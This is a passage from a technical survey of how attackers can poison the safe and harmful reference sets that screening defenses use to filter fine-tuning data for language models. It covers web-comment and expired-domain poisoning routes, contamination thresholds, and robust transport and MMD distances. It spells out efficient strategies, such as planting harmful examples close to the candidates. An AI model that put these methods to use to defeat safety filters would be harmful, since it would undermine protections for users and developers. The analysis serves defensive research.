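A defense that works despite natural error rates of 5% to 15% could still fail against an attack at the same rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested a small safety classifier with random errors in its training labels. Each additional 10% of wrong labels lowered its F1 by only 0.81 points, and it still scored 80.56 with 30% of the labels wrong. Random errors are spread over many topics and go in both directions, so they partly cancel, whereas an attacker would put all the errors where they do the most damage. SOT provides similar evidence about natural errors, since it worked even though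 its harmful reference presumably contained a normal share of BeaverTails' mistakes.

### Text from the web and from models

Some references, such as DSIR's Wikipedia target, consist of web text, which strangers can change without access to anyone's dataset. The best-known estimate of this risk is for an image dataset, LAION-400M, which lists captions and web addresses for about 400 million images. Some of those addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. As Han and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

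Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, made a newer estimate for text. They asked how often something posted in a website's comment section would end up in the data for training a language model. They simulated the postings on saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied the results of three stages:

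- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text.
- Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large training corpus. The estimate is generous because it treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. But it is a percentage of all crawled pages, and the filters discard many clean pages too, so the share of the finished corpus could be higher.

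These figures describe raw web text, and few developers would take 50 task examples straight from a crawl. The web route matters most for large reference sets like DSIR's. An attacker can also use it to reach smaller sets indirectly, through models trained on web text.

Developers increasingly use language models to write or rephrase their data, but this does not reliably clean it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Model-generated data is also the most likely route to Wasserstein contamination. If one model rewrites every example, any bias in its style or judgment shifts the whole reference. The same applies if one model assigns the labels, because its errors are likely to follow a pattern.

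### From a poisoned source to a poisoned reference

A developer who samples from a poisoned source may or may not pick up any of the poison. If a share q of the source is poisoned and the developer draws n examples at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. The table also shows the two web estimates, each treated as the poisoned share of a source.

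| Poisoned share of the source | 50 draws | 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (expired domains) | 0.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.13% (web comments) | 6.3% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% | almost exactly 100% |

The large harmful reference is therefore far more likely to contain some poison, but a few poisoned examples affect it less. At q = 1%, a reference of 5,000 will contain about 50 poisoned examples, usually between 36 and 64, so its contamination rate stays close to the source's 1%.

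The contamination rate is less predictable in the small safe reference. With 50 draws from a source that is 1% poisoned, there is a 60.5% chance of no poisoned examples, a 30.6% chance of one and an 8.9% chance of two or more. A single poisoned example makes up 2% of the reference, so if any poison gets in, the contamination rate is at least double that of the source.

The number of poisoned examples matters as well as the fraction, because 10% of the 50-example safe reference is only five examples. An attacker who can only poison the source is unlikely to get five into the reference by chance. If 1% of the source is poisoned, the chance that 50 random draws include five or more poisoned examples is about 1 in 7,000. Someone who can edit the reference file, however, needs to make only five changes.

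For some attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the data. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. Reference sets may work differently, since in SOT the influence of one safe example shrinks as the set grows. Drawing 500 safe examples instead of 50 would reduce each one's share from 2% to 0.2%, but it would raise the chance of including at least one poisoned example from 39.5% to 99.3%.

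These calculations assume that developers draw examples at random. Developers often choose the examples that look most relevant or best written, and an attacker who can guess how they choose can get more examples into the reference set than random selection would allow.

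## At what contamination rate can no defense tell safe from harmful?

If an attacker controls enough of the references, a defense that relies on them alone can't tell safe data from harmful data. The contamination rate at which this happens depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the safe source and the harmful one. For an attacker who can add or replace examples, this rate is never above 50%, and it is much lower when the two sources are similar.

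### Making two references identical

Suppose a defense sorts texts into two kinds, formal and casual. In the safe source 70% of texts are formal, and in the harmful source 30% are, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.4. A developer draws 50 examples from each source and gets exactly those proportions, so the safe reference has 35 formal and 15 casual texts, and the harmful reference has 15 formal and 35 casual.

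Now an attacker adds 20 casual texts to the safe reference and 20 formal texts to the harmful one. Each reference then has 35 casual and 35 formal texts. The attacker controls 20 of the 70 examples in each, so ε is 28.6%.

The same reasoning works for any two sources. Let P be the clean safe source and Q the clean harmful one, and let A and B be the distributions that the attacker adds to them. The two references look the same when

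(1 − ε) P + ε A = (1 − ε) Q + ε B

which rearranges to

(1 − ε)(P − Q) = ε (B − A)

Add up both sides over the texts that are more common in P than in Q. The left side comes to (1 − ε) × TV. The right side can't exceed ε, because B has a total mass of 1. So the attacker can make the references identical only if

TV ≤ ε / (1 − ε), or equivalently ε ≥ TV / (1 + TV)

Whenever this condition holds, the attacker can make the two references match by adding to each the texts that are more common in the other source. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) use the same condition in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* to show how accurate any estimate from contaminated data can be.

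Once the references are identical, the defender can't tell from them which source is safe. The two references could be exactly the same if the formal-leaning source were harmful and the casual-leaning one safe. Any rule that judges a candidate dataset correctly in one case would get it wrong in the other. Neither a better algorithm nor more data would help. The defender would need knowledge from outside the references, for example from a person who reads the examples.

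An attacker who can replace examples needs a smaller share. Replacing a share ε moves a distribution by at most ε in TV, so an attacker can make the two references identical by changing both once ε reaches TV/2. In the example, the attacker swaps 10 formal texts for casual ones in the safe reference and does the reverse in the harmful one. Each reference then has 25 formal and 25 casual texts, at a contamination rate of 20%.

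Deletion alone is the least efficient attack. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only remove data reaches the limit when the share removed equals TV. Here the attacker would have to delete 20 of the 50 examples in each reference, or 40%, to leave 15 of each kind.

| TV between the sources | Added | Replaced | Deleted |
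|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5% | 10% |

When TV is small, replacing clean examples is about twice as efficient for an attacker as adding bad ones. Vallinayagam and colleagues likewise find that, up to a constant factor, defending against replacement at rate ε takes no more data than defending against addition at rate 2ε. They also find that an attacker gains very little from seeing the sample before acting. The advantage of replacement therefore comes almost entirely from removing clean examples as well as adding bad ones.

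### The source identification game

So far, we have assumed that the attacker corrupts both references. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, reach the same thresholds when only one reference is corrupted. In their game, a defender must decide whether candidate data came from the same source as a reference. The defender knows what share of the reference is corrupted, but not which examples. The attacker draws the candidate data from a different source and wants the defender to accept it.

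The defender can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is rejecting candidate data that came from the same source as the clean reference, and a miss is accepting data from the other source. In the game, the probability of a false alarm must be at most 2^(−λn) for every possible source and every way of corrupting the reference, where n is the number of candidate examples and λ is a positive rate. Within that limit, the defender tries to avoid misses and the attacker tries to cause them.

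Barni and Tondi prove that, with enough data, one strategy is best for the defender whatever the attacker does. If the attacker adds examples, the defender considers every way of discarding a share ε of the reference, and accepts the candidate data if it closely enough matches what remains in at least one case. This strategy requires no knowledge of the harmful source.

The attacker can exploit this caution. If the safe reference contains 35 formal and 35 casual texts, and 20 of the 70 are planted, the defender has to allow for the possibility that all 20 are formal. Removing 20 formal texts leaves 15 formal and 35 casual, the same proportions as the harmful source, so the defender has to accept harmful data. Using the whole reference unchanged would be no better, because an even mix is equally far from the safe and harmful sources.

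Barni and Tondi call the lowest contamination rate at which this happens the blinding corruption level. It is TV/(1 + TV) if the attacker adds examples and TV/2 if the attacker replaces them. Below it, misses also become exponentially rare as the data grows. (For sources like the ones in this example, the paper prints a replacement level of 0.1, but its own formula gives 0.2.)

If the harmful reference is clean, a defense could still reject candidate data that matches it, however corrupt the safe reference is. This works only for the kinds of harm that the harmful reference contains. To prevent a defense with two references from distinguishing safe data from harmful data, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt both, or corrupt the safe one and use a kind of harm that the harmful one doesn't cover.

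### When the attacker also disguises the candidate data

Barni and Tondi also consider an attacker who can alter the candidate data, up to a limit on the average change per example. If the reference is clean, the attacker has to move the whole harmful distribution onto the safe one, which requires an average change per example of at least the earth mover (Wasserstein) distance between them.

Corrupting the reference makes this cheaper. An attacker who has added a share ε to the reference can leave a share ε/(1 − ε) of the candidate data unmatched, and needs to disguise only the rest. The security margin is the largest average change at which the defender can still tell the sources apart. Formally, it is the value of L for which

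min TV(V, P) = ε / (1 − ε)

where the minimum is over all altered versions V of the harmful source that lie within an earth mover distance L of it. If the attacker replaces examples instead, the right side becomes 2ε.

In the example, a change from casual to formal counts as a distance of 1. With a clean reference, the margin is 0.4, so the attacker must rewrite 40% of the candidate texts. The margin falls to 0.289 if added examples make up 10% of the reference, and to 0.2 if the attacker has replaced 10% of it.

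The reduction can be much larger when some texts are harder to disguise than others. Suppose 30% of the harmful data has to move a distance of 0.1, another 10% has to move 0.8, and the rest already matches the safe source. The earth mover distance is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. At a contamination rate of 9.1%, the attacker can leave 10% of the data alone and chooses the part that would have to move 0.8, so the margin drops to 0.03. A defender who tested the two attacks separately could badly underestimate their combined effect.

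### Huber's clipped test

Below the limit, some test can still tell the sources apart. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) found the best such test for two known distributions.

Without contamination, the standard method is the likelihood ratio test. It computes how many times more likely each example is under one source than under the other, then multiplies these ratios. Suppose 12 examples are each three times as likely to come from the safe source. Together they favor it by 3¹², or about 531,000 to 1. An attacker can overturn that by planting a single example that is a million times as likely to come from the harmful source. As *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out, one ratio close to zero or infinity can ruin the product.

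Huber's solution was to clip each ratio, so that it can't go below a floor c or above a cap C. The test then favors P when

Πᵢ min(C, max(c, P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ))) > t

for some threshold t. With a floor of 1/5 and a cap of 5, the attacker in the example would need nine planted examples instead of one to outweigh the 12 clean ones. Huber proved that, with the right floor and cap, this test is minimax optimal, meaning that no other test has a lower error in the worst case.

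The right cap depends on ε. In the formula that Vallinayagam and colleagues give for added examples, C solves

P(H)/C − Q(H) = ε / (1 − ε)

where H is the set of texts whose ratio is above C. A formal text in the running example has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. At ε = 10% the cap is 1.70, at 20% it is 1.27, and at 28.6% it is exactly 1. The floor rises to 1 at the same point. Every text then counts equally for both sources, so the test has no evidence left. This is the same limit as before, and it means that Huber's test keeps working, given enough data, right up to the rate at which every test fails.

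### What if the defender doesn't know ε?

Chen and colleagues consider Huber's test impractical because it requires knowing ε, which a defender can't estimate from the data without knowing something about the contamination.

Setting ε too high is safe but can make the defender use more examples than necessary. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct two sources that differ mainly in one rare kind of text, found in only one of them. When ε is just too low for the attacker to cancel out that clue, the defender needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/TV. At a slightly higher ε, the attacker can cancel it out, and the number becomes proportional to 1/TV².

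With the same two sources, a test can fail completely if ε is set only slightly below the true contamination rate. The attacker can arrange the data so that the average example counts toward the wrong source, and the chance of a wrong verdict then approaches 100% as the sample grows. By contrast, Kamath notes that when estimating an average, it usually doesn't matter much whether the algorithm knows ε.

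Chen and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require knowing the contamination rate ε. It measures what share of the sample falls in the set of texts that are more common in P than in Q, then picks the source whose expected share is closer. Each example counts once, however extreme its likelihood ratio. Given enough data, the test is guaranteed to work whenever TV is greater than 2ε. At TV = 0.4, that means contamination rates below 20%, compared with 28.6% for Huber's test with the correct ε. Replacing a share ε of the sample can't change the measured share by more than ε, so the same guarantee holds against replacement, where 20% is the limit for any test at this TV.

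### Small references and whole files

These limits assume plenty of data. Chen and colleagues prove that the two error probabilities of their test add up to at most

4 exp(−½ n (TV − 2ε)²)

With TV = 0.4 and ε = 10%, it takes 185 examples to bring the bound below 10%. With 50 examples, the size of SOT's safe reference, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is cautious, though, and for formal and casual texts the two error probabilities would add up to only about 6%.

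The defender in the game also judges a whole dataset, which greatly affects the limit. If a share h of a candidate file is harmful and the rest matches the safe source, the TV between the file and the safe source is only h times the TV between harmful and safe texts. A file that is 10% harmful, as in SOT's main tests, therefore has a TV of at most 0.1 from clean data, even if harmful and safe texts have nothing in common. The limit for a verdict on that file is 9.1% for added examples and 5% for replaced ones. Planting five harmful texts beside 50 clean ones reaches 9.1%. The defender then can't rule out that five of the safe texts were the planted ones, in which case the reference without them would be 10% harmful, just like the file.

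SOT ranks individual examples, so this low limit doesn't apply to it directly. Its ranking depends on how much harmful and safe texts differ, which is probably a lot for openly harmful data. For instance, if a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, TV is at least 0.8, and the limits are at least 44% for added examples and 40% for replaced ones. But single examples can be hard to classify even with perfect knowledge of both sources. The probabilities of missing a harmful example and wrongly flagging a safe one add up to at least 1 − TV. At TV = 0.4 that is 60%, whereas a large file from either source would be easy to identify.

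Another assumption is a finite alphabet, meaning a fixed list of possible kinds of example. Barni and Tondi, and Vallinayagam and colleagues, rely on it, and *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) gives its guarantees for this case. Embeddings don't fit this assumption because they almost never repeat. A defender could group embeddings into clusters and count the examples in each, but clustering discards information. If harmful and safe texts had a true TV of 1 but a TV of only 0.4 after clustering, the limit for a defense that saw only the clusters would drop from 50% to 28.6% for added examples and 20% for replaced ones.

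The TV limit also doesn't cover Wasserstein contamination, which Chao and Dobriban study and which lets every example move a little. A tiny shift in every embedding can put the shifted distribution at a TV distance of 1 from the original. To make the safe reference match the harmful source, an attacker who can shift all of it needs to move its examples only by the Wasserstein distance between the two sources, on average.

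### Why real defenses can fail much earlier

Every defense fails above this limit, but a contamination rate below it is safe only for a defense that makes nearly the best possible use of the data. Huber's test has that guarantee because it uses the exact distributions of both sources and adjusts its caps to ε. SOT has only samples and treats them all as clean, with no setting for how much of a reference might be corrupt.

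In practice, an attacker can succeed without making two distributions identical. With SOT, a few planted texts might lift the chosen harmful examples above the 80% cutoff, even if the reference as a whole still looks nothing like harmful data. Some defenses have failed in experiments with only 1% of the trusted set poisoned, far below the 50% limit for sources that don't overlap.

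## How far can a few poisoned points move a Wasserstein distance, and can robust versions prevent it?

If nothing limits how far apart two points can be, a single planted example can move a Wasserstein distance as far as the attacker likes. SOT's cosine distance is bounded, so an attacker who controls a share ε of a reference can change the exact transport cost by at most 2ε. Robust versions of the distance discard far-off points or limit their influence. These versions help much less when the attacker plants harmful examples in the safe reference, because those examples lie close to the candidates that the defense should reject.

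### Small shares and long distances

Let P be the clean reference and G the distribution that the attacker adds, so the observed reference is (1 − ε)P + εG. One way to turn it back into P is to leave the clean part alone and move only the attacker's part. This requires a total movement (mass times distance) of ε · W₁(G, P), where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance used so far.

The more general W_p raises each distance d to the power p before averaging and takes the p-th root at the end:

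W_p(P, Q) = (min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ^p)^(1/p)

Moving only the planted part now costs ε · W_p(G, P)^p before the root, and ε^(1/p) · W_p(G, P) after it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the reference to any candidate data Q can't change by more than the reference itself has moved:

|W_p(observed reference, Q) − W_p(P, Q)| ≤ ε^(1/p) · W_p(G, P)

Suppose an attacker plants 1% of the reference set at a distance of 10 from all the clean examples. W₁ can then change by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and W₂ by at most √0.01 × 10 = 1. W₂ is more sensitive to a small planted share because squaring gives long distances extra weight.

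Both limits depend on how far away the attacker can put the planted examples. One planted example among 50 can change W₁ by 2% of its distance from the clean ones, which is 20 at a distance of 1,000 and 20,000 at a distance of a million. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives the same calculation for a share ε of the mass that moves off to infinity. An ordinary Wasserstein distance on unbounded data has a breakdown point of zero, where the breakdown point is the smallest contamination rate at which an attacker can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong.

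SOT avoids this because cosine distance never exceeds 2, so a planted share ε of the reference can change the transport cost by at most 2ε. The proof can't use the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold for cosine distance (for vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, each 45° step is 0.29 but the full 90° is 1). Instead, keeping the old transport plan for the clean share and matching the planted share in any way adds at most 2ε to the cost. The same argument in reverse shows that the cost can't fall by more than 2ε. The limit holds whether the planted examples are added to the reference or replace clean ones.

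With 50 safe examples, one planted example can change the transport cost by at most 0.04, and five by at most 0.2. The real limit is probably lower, because text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions. If no two embeddings were more than 0.8 apart, five planted examples could change the cost by at most 0.08. These limits apply to exact transport. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* uses a smoothed plan, so its computed costs can differ somewhat. Smoothing doesn't make the method robust, because planted examples still receive their full share of the transported mass.

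### Discarding a share before matching

Ordinary transport is fragile because it must move all the mass, however far away some of it is. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, drop that requirement. Their distance removes a share ε of the mass from each distribution, scales up what remains, and picks the removals that make the result as small as possible:

robust W_p(P, Q) = min W_p(P′, Q′)

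Here P′ and Q′ are the rescaled remainders of P and Q.

Suppose a safe reference has 45 clean examples at 0 on a line and five planted ones at 1,000, and all the candidate data is at 1. The ordinary W₁ distance is 1 without the planted examples and 100.8 with them. With ε set to 10%, the robust version drops the five planted examples because they are farthest from the candidate data, and the distance returns to 1.

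The distance also has a dual form, which describes the same quantity as a maximum instead of a minimum. For p = 1 it is

(1 − ε) · robust W₁(P, Q) = max over f of [average of f over P − average of f over Q − ε · (highest f − lowest f)]

The function f gives every point a score, and the scores of two points can't differ by more than the distance between them. Without the factor 1 − ε and the penalty at the end, this is the standard dual of W₁, where f can increase the difference in averages by giving a very high score to a few points that are very far away. The penalty cancels that increase. In the example, raising the scores of the planted 10% by 1 adds 0.1 to the difference in averages but also 0.1 to the penalty.

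This form is easy to add to software that already searches for the best f. Nietert and colleagues changed one line in the code of an image generator and trained it on 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise, with ε set to 25%. The standard generator reproduced some of the noise, while the modified one largely avoided it. They got a similar result with 80% photographs of faces and 20% digits. In both tests, the contamination looked nothing like the clean data, which is the easiest case for this method.

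### The best possible error

No method can recover the clean distance exactly in every case, since an attacker's examples may look just like rare but genuine ones. The size of the unavoidable error depends on how spread out the clean data is. Nietert and colleagues assume that the clean data has a bounded q-th moment, meaning that the average of the points' distances from some center, each raised to the power q, is at most M^q. A higher q leaves less room for clean points far from the center.

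For ε up to 49%, they prove that the worst-case error of the best possible method is at most of the order of

M · ε^(1/p − 1/q)

This is also the smallest achievable order of error if the space contains two points far enough apart. For ε up to 33%, the robust distance achieves this order, plus an error of at most 3ε times the true distance. That additional error is at most 3% of the true distance at ε = 1% and 30% at ε = 10%.

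The table shows the main term as a multiple of M. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

| Distance and assumption | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| W₁, q = 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| W₁, q = 4 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| W₁, bounded data | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| W₂, q = 4 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| W₂, bounded data | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The first entry comes from comparing two cases. In the first, all the clean data is at a single point. In the second, 99% is at that point and 1% is a genuine minority at distance 10. The root second moment in the second case is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1, so both cases satisfy the assumption with M = 1. A defender who sees the second pattern can't tell whether the 1% is a genuine minority or the attacker's work. The W₁ distance between the two cases is 0.1, so any answer is off by at least half that distance, 0.05, in one of them.

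For bounded data, the best possible error grows as ε^(1/p), and so does the error of the ordinary distance. Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, use the general rule for W₁, which is that it can't exceed the diameter of the data times the total variation distance. A defense with a cosine cost therefore gains no better growth rate from a robust distance. It can still gain a better constant if the clean examples form a tight cluster and the planted ones lie far outside it. (Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, so SOT's exact transport cost is half of a squared W₂ distance, and the theorems for p = 2 are the relevant ones.)

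*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2024) extends the results to replacement contamination, with the same dependence on ε. It also shows that the robust distance breaks down when an attacker can replace a third of each distribution, which is enough to make the distance between any two distributions zero. The attacker replaces a third of each distribution with mass from the other, and the robust distance then discards the third in which they still differ, as if it were contamination.

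This is worse than the limit for the best possible test, which is 50% when two sources have nothing in common. The same reasoning applies to overlapping sources, such as the formal and casual texts in the earlier example, which have a TV of 0.4. Their robust distance can fall to zero at 13.3% contamination, while the limit for any test is 20%. Between those two rates, the robust distance fails even though the references still contain enough information to tell the sources apart.

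### Medians instead of averages

Another approach keeps all the data but replaces averages with a median that is less sensitive to extreme values. Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues (2020), in *When OT meets MoM*, start from the dual form of W₁, which depends on the average score over each sample. They split the sample into blocks, average the scores within each block, and take the median of those averages. An extreme example can ruin its own block's average but not the median, as long as most blocks are clean.

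The number of blocks must therefore be more than twice the number of planted examples. With five planted examples among 50, that means at least 11 blocks of four or five examples each. The theorem's formula suggests 23 blocks of about two examples each. Averages over so few examples are very noisy.

In practice, fewer blocks may be enough, because several outliers often fall into the same block. In a test with 500 points, including 50 outliers, 70 blocks were enough, although the worst case requires more than 100. The gains in image generation were small. With 1.5% of the training images contaminated, the robust version lowered a standard measure of error from 57 to 55.9 on one dataset and from 13.8 to 13.2 on another.

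The theory also requires the contaminated share to shrink as the sample grows. The error of Staerman and colleagues' median-of-means estimator is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of outliers, so if that share stays constant, more data does not reduce the error to zero. Nietert and colleagues show that, with a constant share of randomly placed outliers, the estimator converges to the distance between the contaminated distributions. With large blocks, every block contains about the same share of poison, so the median can't remove it.

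### Charging for mass instead of requiring it

Unbalanced transport lets the plan move too much or too little mass but charges for the difference. A common version minimizes

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + τ · (penalty for departing from P + penalty for departing from Q)

When τ is very large, this is ordinary transport. When τ is small, leaving a distant point unmatched adds less to the objective than transporting it. The user sets τ instead of ε, and the share of points left unmatched depends on the data.

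An earlier paper also titled *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee et al., 2020) uses a total variation penalty. This is equivalent to ordinary transport with a capped cost, where any distance above the cap counts as the cap. A share ε of planted examples can then change the total by at most ε times the cap. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so only a cap below 2 would have any effect. But a cap of 0.5 would also treat distances of 0.6 and 1.2 as equal, and the defense would lose any information in that difference.

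With other penalties, the influence of outliers can level off gradually. *Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport* (2022), which matches both the examples and the features of two datasets, bounds this influence by a quantity that approaches a ceiling exponentially. One result in *MMD-Regularized Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2020) bounds the effect of a single outlier by its share of the mass times its average transport cost to the other distribution. But that bound grows without limit as the outlier moves away, and ordinary optimal transport also satisfies it.

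*Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (Balaji and colleagues, 2020) proves under mild assumptions that its robust cost is at most a constant multiple of the cost without outliers. This guarantee, like Mukherjee and colleagues', limits how much an attacker can increase the distance. But an attacker who plants harmful examples in the safe reference wants to reduce the distance from harmful candidates to the reference.

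In experiments, unbalanced transport helped with some kinds of contamination. *Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) compared two generators trained on data with 1% to 2% outliers. The one based on ordinary transport had to match both the outliers and the rest of the data, and it produced samples that belonged to neither group. The unbalanced one did better on both toy data and images. Choosing τ involves a tradeoff, though. *Robust Barycenter Estimation using Semi-Unbalanced Neural Optimal Transport* (2024), which averages several distributions, found that a small τ rejected outliers, while a larger one gave a more precise average because it used all the data.

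A defender who suspects only the reference set can relax the constraint on that side alone. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a one-sided relaxation to fit models to contaminated data. This suits screening because the defense already chooses the weights on the candidate side.

### Robust matches and cleaned samples

A Wasserstein distance can break down while much of the underlying transport map, which gives each point's destination, stays reliable. *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles* (2024) connects the map's breakdown point to Tukey depth, which measures how central a point is. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any flat boundary through it. González-Sanz and Avella Medina (2026), in *Breakdown properties of optimal transport maps*, show that the breakdown point at each location equals its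 depth for a broad class of transport costs, not only squared distance.

On a line, the optimal transport map matches percentiles. If the candidate data is clean and the attacker corrupts the reference, the median candidate maps to the reference median, and sending it arbitrarily far away takes 50% contamination. For a candidate at the 5th percentile, 5% is enough. An attacker therefore needs a much smaller share of the reference to redirect candidates at the edge of the data than those in the middle. In a fine-tuning file that is 10% harmful, the harmful examples may well be near the edge.

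Xu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to clean a sample. Their method leaves out a share ε of the data, choosing the subset to keep so that its distribution is as far as possible from that of the full contaminated sample. This removes far-off points, because leaving them out changes the distribution most. Checking every subset is impractical, so they offer three approximations. The simplest scores each point by how much the distribution changes when it alone is removed. This works for isolated outliers but misses clusters, so it could fail on a batch of similar planted texts.

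The guarantee covers outliers that are either so far from the clean data that the method is certain to remove them, or close to the clean data. The method may keep the close ones because they hardly affect the distance. But a harmful text that closely resembles a normal task example could be exactly what an attacker wants to plant in a safe reference. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for clean data with limited variance, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. That proof applies only when the number of dimensions is at most about 1/ε, again up to a constant, which is roughly ten at ε = 10%, whereas embeddings have thousands.

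### What robustness costs

The defender has to choose ε, τ or the number of blocks without knowing how much poison there is. Setting ε too low can leave most of the damage in place. In the case with five planted examples at 1,000, setting ε to 5% instead of 10% leaves a distance of 53.5, while the true value is 1.

Nietert and colleagues suggest discarding different amounts of mass and plotting the remaining transport cost. In this example, each 1% discarded cuts the cost by about 10 until the planted examples are gone, and by only 0.01 after that. The curve bends at the true contamination rate. They prove that this works if every outlier is farther from all the clean data, and from any outliers in the other collection, than any two clean points are from each other. Without that separation, the bend may be missing. If the planted examples were at 1, next to the candidate data, the curve would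 have no bend because each 1% discarded would cut the cost by 0.01 from the start.

Setting ε too high discards good examples. At ε = 10%, a robust distance discards the five of 50 safe examples that are hardest to match with the candidate data, whether or not any are poisoned. These could be the only examples of an unusual but legitimate request. Someone who controls the candidate data can also influence which safe examples are discarded. For instance, leaving out a topic makes the safe examples on that topic harder to match.

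Discarding examples also does little against Wasserstein contamination, because no example stands out. Chao and Dobriban found that nothing beats the ordinary average in this case.

Even without an attacker, having only n examples in d dimensions adds an error that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). With n = 50, this factor is 0.27 in three dimensions, 0.68 in ten and 0.96 in 100. Halving the error in ten dimensions would take 1,024 times as many examples. Nietert and colleagues note that the rate is uninformative once d exceeds about the logarithm of n, which is 3.9 for 50 examples. With median-of-means transport, the error shrinks slightly more slowly, as n^(−1/(d+2)).

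Real embeddings may be easier than this suggests. If the clean data lies in a subspace with k dimensions, a modified version of the 2024 method replaces d with k. Even so, 50 examples would give a useful guarantee only if k were very small. The ordinary Wasserstein distance has the same problem, so any transport distance computed from 50 examples may be imprecise, even without an attack.

### An accurate distance can still give the wrong ranking

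The theorems limit the error in the overall distance between two collections. A filter has to rank individual examples correctly, and that ranking can change a lot even when the error in the distance is small.

Suppose all 50 safe examples are at 0, an ordinary candidate is at 0.2 and a harmful one is at 1. The defense uses no harmful reference or smoothing and chooses the candidate weights that give the smallest W₁ distance to the safe reference, so it puts all the weight on the ordinary candidate. The attacker then replaces five of the safe examples. The robust version in the table discards 10% of the reference.

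| Planted examples | Ordinary distance | Weight on harmful candidate | Robust distance | Weight on harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0% | 0.20 | 0% |
| Five at −1,000 | 100.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0% |
| Five at 1 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.18 | 11.1% |

Planting five examples at −1,000 ruins the distance but not the weights, since the ordinary candidate is still the closest match for every safe example. Planting them at 1 changes the distance by only 0.02, but the harmful candidate now matches a tenth of the reference perfectly. The robust version makes this slightly worse because it has to discard five examples, and the clean ones are now farther from their matches than the planted ones, so it discards clean examples and keeps all the planted ones.

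*On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (Fatras, 2022) describes the same problem in general. Most robust methods define an outlier as a point far from the other distribution, but the paper also considers outliers that lie closer to it than the clean data does, such as a picture of a dog labeled as a wolf when the task is to match wolves with dogs. In an illustration with two contaminated clouds of 75 points, six outliers were far from both clouds and four were close to the opposite one. With a small τ, unbalanced transport ignored the six distant outliers but gave the other four more weight than the clean points.

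Fatras's method trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart, then removes any point that the classifier assigns to the wrong one, or increases the penalty for moving it. The training discourages the classifier from memorizing wrong labels. The method worked on toy data with 10% of this kind of contamination. A defender could train a similar classifier on the safe and harmful references and look for examples in the safe reference that it classifies as harmful. That would work only if most of each reference were clean and the classifier still classified the planted texts as harmful.

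SOT is more complicated than the example in the table because it also pushes data away from a harmful reference and smooths its transport plans. The number of planted examples needed to change its decisions depends on those details, so a bound on the distance alone isn't enough to determine it.

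## Is MMD safer, and what do robust kernel methods guarantee?

With a bounded kernel, an attacker who controls a share ε of a reference set can change its MMD from the candidate data by at most a fixed multiple of ε, however extreme the planted examples are. An ordinary Wasserstein distance has no such limit unless the distances between points are bounded. But the limit protects a defense only if the MMD between safe and harmful data is clearly larger than the change an attacker can cause, and whether it is depends on the kernel.

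### Why a bounded kernel limits the damage

MMD compares average feature vectors, also called mean embeddings. If P is the clean reference and G is the distribution that the attacker adds, the mean embedding of the contaminated reference is

(1 − ε) μ_P + ε μ_G

This lies at a distance of ε · ‖μ_G − μ_P‖, or ε · MMD(G, P), from the clean one. If the kernel is never negative and never exceeds K, the two within-group terms of the squared MMD add up to at most 2K, and the between-group term can only lower the total. MMD(G, P) is therefore at most √(2K), and by the triangle inequality

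|MMD(observed reference, Q) − MMD(P, Q)| ≤ ε · MMD(G, P) ≤ ε√(2K)

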